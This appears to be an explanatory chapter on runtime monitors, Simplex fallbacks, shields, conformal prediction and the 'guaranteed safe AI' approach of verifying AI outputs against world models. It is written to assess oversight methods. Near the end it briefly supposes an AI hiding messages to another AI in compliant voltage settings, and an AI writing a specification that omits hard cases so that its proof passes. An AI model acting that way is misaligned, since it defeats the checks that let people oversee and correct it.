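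ModelPlex, a method developed by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives monitors from a verified model and proves them correct. As long as the measurements pass the check, the real run is one that the model allows, so the safety proof applies to it. For the cart with ordinary disturbances, the check at each step is

|x' - 1.2x - u| ≤ 0.1,

where u is the action the controller chose.

The weakest assumption can be a poor choice for an alarm. To stay safe for one more step, the cart needs only |0.5x + w| ≤ 1. This condition fails just as the cart leaves the safe stretch, so the alarm would come too late. The stricter check above fails at the first gust, when a cart that was at 0.8 or below is still safe.

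*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses a model of the rest of the system to derive the weakest condition on a perception network's outputs under which the guarantee holds. Proving that the network always meets this condition is infeasible, so the method monitors the network's outputs for violations instead.

An assumption about a probability takes longer to check, because a single gust is consistent with a rate of 1 percent per step. Observing 25 gusts in 500 steps would be strong evidence against that rate, since the expected number is five and the probability of 25 or more is about one in ten billion.

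At the new rate of 5 percent, the 25 gusts needed to raise the alarm take about 500 steps to arrive. Three gusts in a row push the cart out even from near the centre, and sometimes three gusts can do so with an ordinary step between the first two. The probability that the cart leaves within those 500 steps is about 6 to 11 percent, depending on the ordinary disturbances.

A monitor can react sooner by keeping a running score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by 5 after each gust and by 0.95/0.99 (about 0.96) after each calm step. Each factor is the probability of that observation at a gust rate of 5 percent divided by its probability at 1 percent. If the rate is still 1 percent, the expected score stays the same at each step, so by the supermartingale bound used for certificates, the probability that the score ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.1 percent. If the rate is 5 percent, the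 score reaches 1,000 after about 190 steps on average. By then, the probability that the cart has left is about 2 to 4 percent.

This calculation assumes that the rate is already 5 percent when monitoring begins. If the rate changes later, the score may be close to zero by then. Resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1 prevents this, but then false alarms will eventually occur.

A monitor also can't check what its sensors don't measure. If the cart's motor loses half its strength, the quantity the monitor checks becomes 0.35x + w, which looks like an ordinary disturbance when the cart is near the centre. The fault is easiest to detect far from the centre, where the cart depends most on its motor. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, describes monitors that show when an earlier verification has become invalid, but notes that monitoring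 cannot guarantee all behaviour beforehand.

### Switching to a backup controller

An alarm is useful only if the machine can respond to it safely. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered for control systems, combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified backup, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex because design-time evidence cannot guarantee that a system will encounter only behaviour its designers anticipated.

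For the cart, the backup can be u = -0.7x, and the monitor can accept the learned controller's action if |1.2x + u| ≤ 0.9 and otherwise use the backup. At x = 0.8, this accepts any action between -1.86 and -0.06. With disturbances of at most 0.1, the cart then stays in [-1, 1] forever whatever the learned controller does, so the engineer no longer has to verify the network.

Bansal and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It requires that the monitor accept only safe actions, that every safe state have a verified action leading to another safe state, and that the operating conditions continue to hold. Their design also lets the learned planner try to find a safe action before the backup takes over.

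More unusually, it lets the safety layer use the learned system's lane detection, so that the car doesn't brake hard for an obstacle in another lane. This provably preserves the original guarantee, which covers cases where only obstacle detection fails, as long as neither detector depends on the other's output. The guarantee doesn't cover failures of both detectors at once, which glare could cause. Using lane detection can make such failures more dangerous, because a wrong lane estimate may lead the safety layer to ignore a real obstacle.

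Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested Simplex on two physical machines. The first was an inverted pendulum controlled by a network with 128 hidden units. The monitor calculated an index that was 0 when the pendulum was balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup could recover. It switched to the backup at 1 and returned control to the network only below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching between the two. When a push led the network towards instability, the backup restored balance.

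The second machine was a rover with a LiDAR sensor. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. At the network's normal top speed of 1 metre per second, the rover travels at most 10 centimetres in that time, and then needs more distance to brake.

These experiments did not establish a complete guarantee. The pendulum's monitor should have checked the predicted next state, because one bad action could put the pendulum in a state from which it could not recover. Nesti and colleagues omitted this check because time limits were tight and the problem never occurred in their tests. They checked the recovery region by sampling its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5 percent, and acknowledge that this gives no absolute guarantee. They also made the rover's side safety zones smaller than they would be in a cautious design,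 because larger zones would have caused too many unnecessary stops in the two-metre-wide corridor.

Sometimes there is no safe fallback. An aircraft in flight, for example, cannot stop the way a car often can. Suppose a gust of 0.6 could hit the cart at every step, and its motor can push with at most 0.7. From x = 0.6, even full power leaves the cart at 0.72 - 0.7 + 0.6 = 0.62 after a gust. Two more gusts take it to 0.644 and then 0.673, and if they continue, it eventually leaves the safe stretch. The same happens from every position above 0.5, so the monitor must intervene before the cart passes 0.5.

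The size of the verified recovery region also determines how much freedom the learned controller has. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) therefore use several backup controllers in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. The system computes a safe region for the current context and switches to the backup that best suits that context. In their experiments, the system stayed safe when they injected faults.

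### Filtering actions with a shield

A shield lets the learned controller choose actions but blocks unsafe ones. Classic shields block every action that could lead to a violation. This is too strict for the cart with gusts, because every action leaves some risk. Probabilistic shields allow a limited risk instead.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed a shield for models in which the transition probabilities are known only to lie in certain sets. It works with a budget for the probability of failure:

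1. Before deployment, compute an upper bound on the lowest risk achievable from each state, assuming the worst probabilities in the sets.
2. Set the starting budget to the permitted probability of failure.
3. At each step, give every possible next state a budget at least as large as its bound. Allow an action only if the worst-case average of these budgets is within the current budget.
4. Continue with the budget of the state that the system actually reaches.

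For example, suppose a robot has a budget of 5 percent. A shortcut has at most a 10 percent chance of leading to a place where the bound is 30 percent, and otherwise leads to a place where it is 1 percent. The worst-case average is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9 percent, so the shield allows the shortcut, but it would block it if the budget were 3 percent. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that the total probability of failure never exceeds the starting budget, whichever allowed actions the controller chooses.

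They tested the shield on two variants of each of three simulated tasks, including Pacman. They estimated the transition probabilities from 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action, with 95 percent confidence in the whole model. Shields based on single best estimates often earned high rewards but often missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. Shields based on sets of probabilities met the requirement, but on one Pacman variant, the sets from small samples were too wide to build any shield. Each safety rate came from only 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the theorem is stronger evidence than the experiment.

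The theorem holds only if the sets contain the true probabilities. Samples alone cannot rule out an unseen transition, so the engineer must also know which transitions are possible, or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have. If the gust rate changes after sampling, the sets may no longer contain the true probabilities, and the shield can be wrong, as can the original proof.

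Some methods update the shield as data arrive. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this during training, but it assumes that the environment doesn't change and that its states and possible transitions are known. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repairs the shield's logical specification while the system runs. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) notes that methods that revise the safety model from data need a formal guarantee of the model's accuracy to be provably safe.

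A shield computed from a finite abstraction is also limited by the abstraction's size, because it needs a risk bound for every cell and the engineer needs samples for every action in every cell. The shield can leave out variables that don't affect safety, but in a crowded environment many variables do. Delgrange concludes that shields and certificates rely on assumptions that fail in open-ended settings, where guarantees matter most.

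### Conformal prediction when conditions shift

Pedestrians and drivers are hard to model with equations, so many planners predict their paths and keep a margin around each prediction. Conformal prediction sets the margin from past errors. Suppose a planner has recorded 99 errors, and the 90th smallest is 0.8 metres. If the next error is equally likely to hold any rank among the resulting 100 errors, it is at most 0.8 metres with at least 90 percent probability.

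Conformal prediction works for any distribution of errors, but the old and new errors must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that updating the safety margins can invalidate the guarantee, because the machine behaves differently afterward, which may change the errors.

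A small shift in the environment's distribution weakens a probabilistic guarantee by a limited amount. Total variation distance measures such a shift as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves, for its own application, that a shift of at most ρ in this distance lowers the guaranteed probability by at most ρ. But small shifts at each step add up over a run. Raising the cart's gust rate from 1 to 5 percent is a shift of 0.04 in one step and about 0.31 over ten, because the probability of ten calm steps falls from about 90 to 60 percent. By this bound, a 90 percent guarantee about ten-step runs could fall to about 59 percent.

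Robust conformal prediction widens the margin enough to cover any shift up to a chosen size. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that nobody can determine this size without prior knowledge. To keep the correction small, they measure a feature of the current surroundings, such as traffic density, and train a generative model to produce prediction errors typical of those conditions.

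In a simulation, a vehicle had to avoid two others in a two-lane corridor. The generative model was trained on five of the ten shifted environments. When the planner fixed its whole path at the start, margins based on the original data led to frequent safety violations. Synthetic data without the robust correction also led to violations. With the correction, the vehicle was almost always safe, and the predictions met the 90 percent target in all ten environments.

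Replanning at every step reduced collisions even when the margins were wrong, so a low collision rate doesn't by itself show that the margins are valid. Computation took less than half a second per step with 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples, but each simulated step lasted an eighth of a second, so the method may be too slow to run in real time. It also doesn't cover people who change their behaviour in response to the vehicle.

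*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that a new driving plan changes how pedestrians behave, which changes the margin the car needs, which changes the plan again. The method starts with a margin known to be large enough, records the pedestrians' behaviour, and recalibrates. Before using a new plan, it adds an allowance equal to the size of the change in the plan multiplied by a limit on how strongly pedestrians can react.

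The test used a simulated car and pedestrian, with 1,000 runs per update and a coverage target of 90 percent. The robust margin settled at about 0.78 and met the target. A margin calibrated only once, at about 0.54, almost never contained the pedestrian's whole path. Recalibrating without the allowance also brought coverage close to zero in the early updates, though it later recovered. Coverage measures how often the predictions held, so these results don't show how often the car hit the pedestrian.

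In a second test, a drone flew among five others, and its margin shrank from 8 metres to about 1. No method caused a collision, probably because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions, so the benefit was less caution rather than fewer collisions. The paper proves that the margin converges if a feedback factor is below one third, but this test used 0.6, so the theorem doesn't explain why the margin converged here. The safety guarantee also requires a limit on how strongly others react. For real pedestrians, someone would have to estimate that limit, and a stronger reaction would be another mismatch with the model.

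## Judging proposals to verify advanced AI against a model of the world

Some researchers want to apply the kind of proof used for cars and drones to far more capable AI systems, whose outputs could include engineering designs, research plans and instructions to a power grid. They call this approach guaranteed safe AI, after *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues.

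Nora Ammann, a co-author, summarises the design in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The AI does not act on the world directly. Its outputs first go through a check with three components:

- a world model, which describes what could happen as a result of an output;
- a safety specification, which states what outcomes are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the output meets the specification in the model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

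These are the environment model, the property and the verification method of earlier sections, but they have to cover much more. The cart's environment model is one line of arithmetic, while the world model for an AI that designs medicines would have to include human bodies.

### The argument, one premise at a time

The case for the design rests on four premises:

1. Someone can build a model that allows every effect of the AI's outputs that matters for safety.
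2. Someone can write a specification that excludes every seriously harmful outcome.
3. For enough useful outputs, a verifier can prove that the specification holds in the model, or that the probability of violating it is below an agreed limit.
4. Only outputs that pass the check take effect.

If all four premises are true, the outputs cause serious harm with at most the agreed probability. A critic therefore has to reject at least one premise. If only premise 3 is false, the result is useless but not dangerous, because the check blocks almost everything. The earlier exchange about coarse-graining mostly concerned this case.

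In practice, nobody will be certain of premises 1 and 2. Let b be the bound that the verifier proves, m the probability that something relevant happens that the model does not allow, and s the probability of a harmful outcome that the specification accepts. If premise 4 holds, then

probability of serious harm ≤ b + m + s.

Suppose b is one in a million, m is 1 percent and s is zero. The total is just over 1 percent, and a proof that made b a thousand times smaller would barely change it. Proofs reduce only b, and estimates of m and s have to come from experiments, experience and judgement.

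Premises 1 and 3 also conflict. A model that allows more behaviour is more likely to cover what really happens, but it makes the property harder to prove. The cart's one-step safety proof works for any disturbance up to 0.5 and fails for anything larger.

### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Ammann quotes the critic Andrew Dickson, who argues that any proof will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson's example is the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that bugs would not make its software fail, but their proof did not cover the landing itself or hardware faults such as a short circuit or a faulty transistor. Dickson adds that predictions about the world need detailed data about its starting conditions.

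Ammann replies that a model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. A model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature can be right without predicting the temperature. Such a model can combine probabilities with nondeterminism, and it doesn't need precise starting conditions. The cart's proof likewise covers every start in [-1, 1] and shows only that the next position is within 0.6 of the centre.

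She also argues that a model can often leave out fine detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the bat's soft rubber hitting the ball, but adding three springs to the model approximated this well enough for the robot to beat most human players. As Ammann acknowledges, this approximation has no certified error bound. Winning most matches doesn't show that the model is sound, because a sound model has to cover every shot and a robot can win while misjudging some.

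Ammann is right that a useful guarantee doesn't need a perfect model, but it is harder to know whether a model is sound. Engineers can measure how fast a battery heats up and add a margin, but they have no comparable way to bound how people will respond to a new idea. A model that allows any response is sound, but it also allows people to cause a disaster after any output, so the verifier could never approve anything.

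Run-time monitors and backup controllers offer some protection against a wrong model, and Ammann relies on both. They work best when harm develops slowly and someone can reverse it, as when a monitor disconnects an overheating battery. A monitor cannot withdraw a method for making a weapon once it has been published.

Ammann also points out that every strategy for making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit so others can examine them. This is an advantage over an unexplained test score. She concedes that today's formally verified systems are simpler than those this approach would have to handle, and that they take a lot of labour to build. She expects AI to help people build better models faster.

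### Can anyone specify harm?

A specification has to state precisely what must not happen, but "harm" has no agreed definition. Even agreed goals can conflict. A drug that saves many lives and causes a few deaths may be acceptable, depending on who accepts the risk and what the alternatives are. Many ordinary programs also have no precise description of what they should do, as the title of Mike Dodds' essay for Galois, *Specifications Don't Exist*, suggests.

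The best reply is that a specification can exclude serious harm without defining it, by setting limits strict enough that no such harm can occur within them. For example, a battery that stays within its temperature limits won't catch fire from overheating, and engineers can specify those limits without a theory of human welfare. The limits may also exclude some harmless behaviour, but this is often acceptable in engineering.

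This becomes much harder when an output works by influencing people. A rule that an AI's advice must never change an important decision would prevent many harms but would also make the advice pointless. A weaker rule has to distinguish good influence from bad, which brings back the original problem.

Another difficulty is that bad outcomes also happen without the AI. A storm may cause a blackout whatever a grid controller does, so a strict limit on the probability of blackouts could rule out a controller that makes them rarer. In *Safeguarded AI*, her 2026 thesis for a research programme on such guarantees, Ammann suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing. This makes it less likely that a controller is rejected for harm it didn't cause, but the model then has to predict what would happen both with and without the AI.

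The people at risk may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Ammann wants them to deliberate about specifications, and the thesis includes research on combining their preferences. Such a process could make a specification more legitimate, but the participants could still overlook a serious harm.

### Can anyone find the proofs?

Most of the methods in earlier sections that cover every state can handle only a few state variables, while the largest AI models have many billions of parameters. Verification would be far from feasible if it required a proof about everything such a model might do.

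The main reply is to verify the AI's output instead of the AI. Suppose a large model designs a battery controller with two state variables and supplies a barrier function for it. The verifier has to check only the controller and the barrier function. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) uses the term "certifiable machine learning" for AI systems that produce a checkable certificate with each result.

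Verifying an AI's output against a model of the world works when the output is a well-defined object, such as a program, a schedule or a small controller. It doesn't help with an AI that talks to people, because nobody can express the effects of a conversation as a few equations.

Dickson also objects that advocates promise proofs of zero failures when they could at best offer estimates. Ammann calls this a false choice and describes several kinds of guarantee:

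- A yes-or-no proof, for example that two subsystems never run at the same time.
- A sound bound, for example that a part has at most a 1 percent chance of exceeding 15 °C.
- A proof of convergence, which shows that a calculation would reach a correct bound if it ran for long enough. The current answer may still be wrong.

The last of these is much weaker than the others. If a simulation of the cart has not yet produced a gust, it estimates the risk of leaving the safe stretch as zero. More runs would eventually correct this, but no one can tell from the estimate alone that it is wrong.

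Dickson also objects that guarantees will cover only short periods. Ammann answers that short periods can be enough if operators approve a system for a limited time and then either verify it again or shut it down. In a design called black-box Simplex, the verifier proves only that the system will stay in states from which a simpler controller can recover for at least the next two steps. This approach suits a car that can brake, but not an action whose harm appears years later, such as releasing an organism, unless the model covers those years.

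A highly capable AI might also hide harmful effects in an output that passes the check. A proof can rule this out only if the model includes the channel that the AI uses. Suppose an AI running a power grid encodes messages to another AI in tiny changes to its voltage settings. Every voltage could stay within its limits, so a proof about those limits would still hold.

### Bounded systems and whole societies

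Some of the disagreement comes from people discussing systems of very different sizes. Ammann cites passenger aircraft, railways and autonomous vehicles as current or near-future applications. Dickson is concerned with major threats from AI, many of which involve people and institutions. The premises are much easier to defend for a single machine:

| Premise | Battery controller on a local grid | AI adviser with millions of users |
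|---|---|---|
| The model allows every relevant effect | Engineers can measure limits on temperature, current and demand | The model has to cover people's decisions and the reactions of firms, governments and other AIs |
| The specification excludes serious harm | Engineers can use existing safety limits | People disagree about what counts as harm |
| A verifier can prove it | Current methods can handle a few variables | Nobody has a suitable model to use in a proof |
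| Only approved outputs take effect | A physical switch can enforce this | Someone can run a copy without the check |

Even the battery's model leaves out some events, such as sabotage or a flood. But engineers know the common ways batteries fail, and they can test their assumptions on many similar units.

For society, premise 4 has to apply to every sufficiently powerful AI, because one developer could skip the check and cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Ammann argues that guarantees could help, since parties that don't trust one another could each verify the same proof. They would still have to agree to use the check and accept its results.

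### ARIA's programme and its change of direction

ARIA published the original thesis of its Safeguarded AI programme in early 2024. According to Ammann, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a check like the one described above. Its three tracks covered tools, machine learning and applications.

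In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning track shortly before applications for its second phase closed. The track was meant to fund a team to build specialised AI that could use the programme's tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Dalrymple now expected general-purpose models to gain many of the specialised AI's intended abilities anyway, and thought that ARIA would probably not have selected any team.

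ARIA moved the £18 million earmarked for this work to the tools track. Another reason for changing course, Ammann writes in the May 2026 thesis, was that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now focuses more on making society resilient to AI. The lower chance of agreement affects premise 4, since a gatekeeper protects society only if developers adopt it.

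The first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send data over the internet instead of dedicated wires. Dalrymple said the programme had adopted the new range of applications because it needed results sooner, since AI might change society earlier than expected, and because feedback comes much faster in information technology. The toolkit should also help people oversee AI systems that carry out long, complex research tasks on their own.

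HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, is a precedent for these proposals. Attackers spent a long time trying to break into real machines, including a crewed helicopter. The formally verified components, such as seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood the attacks. Ammann notes that the effort of writing formal proofs has grown quickly with the size of the software, and expects AI to change this.

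Software also fits the four premises better than society does. The program's code and the rules for how a processor runs it provide most of the model. A specification can be as simple as "never read memory outside the allowed area". A proof still depends on the hardware working as described.

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project funded under the programme's 2026 cybersecurity call. Keystone aims to produce machine-checked proofs about the software that runs language models for many customers at once. A flaw in that software could interrupt the service or leak one customer's data to another on the same processor. The call's premise is that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a proof checker can reject an AI's mistakes.

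The programme has kept some broader aims. Its thesis proposes neural certificates for verifying physical systems with neural controllers, such as a power grid whose stability is too hard to prove by hand. The planned software would store each certificate with the model it applies to, and keep any counterexamples for the next search. Ammann describes certificates as taking far less computation to check than to find, which is often true, but in the hardware experiments of Giacobbe and colleagues, the final check took longer than training on almost every task.

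The programme also aims for a common basis for different modelling languages but does not have one yet. Ammann compares this basis to the relational model of 1970, the foundation of the database language SQL. The thesis also lists an open question that limits the slogan about trust, because how much AI can help still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is.

Other groups make similarly limited claims. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) accepts that formal verification can't remove every risk, but argues that securing even part of the infrastructure would leave AI agents fewer weaknesses to exploit. In *Expert Survey* (2025), specialists in AI safety and security rated research areas by importance and tractability. Six of the ten most promising areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities, and practical evaluation and monitoring ranked above theoretical work. The survey predates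 most of the recent progress in AI theorem proving, which may have made formal methods more tractable.

### What AI theorem proving changes

Until recently, formally verified software took expert teams years to write. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) concludes that AI can now produce verified mathematics, and that the remaining questions are what it costs, who can afford it and how to govern its reliability.

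The paper's examples include a new bound in a long-standing problem about the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. An AI system found the bound on its own, and its lab published the result after a machine check in Lean and an outside review. Another AI agent produced a machine-checked development of the Riemann hypothesis for curves, a theorem proved by hand decades ago.

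AI provers have made similar progress on software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs cover the compiled code that the computer runs, so a faulty compiler could not invalidate them. They total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), an average of almost 1.5 million per library.

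The proof is too long for anyone to read, but people do not need to read it if a reliable checker accepts it. They do need to read the specifications and assumptions, because the checker cannot verify that these are the right ones. They also need evidence that the proof applies to the version of the software in use.

All this greatly strengthens premise 3 for software and mathematics, but it supports premise 1 much less. A theorem about prime numbers defines everything it refers to, so no measurement could show that its proof used the wrong model. For the cart, however, no proof can show that real disturbances stay within 0.1.

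Faster proofs can still help indirectly. If a proof takes minutes instead of months, engineers can widen the model and prove the property again whenever a monitor detects something unexpected. They can also use more detailed models. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, also favours continuous monitoring and updating for the security of AI systems, and supports this position with a proof based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Such general limits don't rule out proofs about particular systems, such as the cart.

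Automatic proof also creates a new risk if the AI writes the specification or the world model, because it can then make the proof easier by leaving out the difficult cases. ARIA expects that AI trained to satisfy a proof checker will find it harder to cheat than AI trained to pass tests, because a proof has to cover every case, but this holds only while the specification is fixed.

### Questions to ask when someone says an AI system is verified

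Earlier sections listed what a claim about a controller has to state. For a claim about advanced AI, it is also worth asking:

- **What did the proof cover?** It could be the AI itself, one of its outputs or the software that runs it. A proof that a server keeps customers' data separate doesn't show that the AI gives safe advice.
- **What does the model leave out, and who looked for omissions?** The strongest evidence comes from people who tried to find real behaviour that the model does not allow.
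- **Can anyone describe a harmful outcome that meets the specification?** If so, the proof doesn't rule that outcome out.
- **Is the result a sound bound or an estimate, and how long does it apply?** A bound for the next hour says nothing about harm that appears next year.
- **Can an independent party run the checker on the version in use?** Updating the AI or its software may make the proof irrelevant.
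- **Did the AI write any of the assumptions?** If so, someone else should review them, however carefully the checker examined the proof.
- **What happens when the check fails?** Ask whether the developer has ever held back a system for this reason, and whether anyone could have used it anyway.
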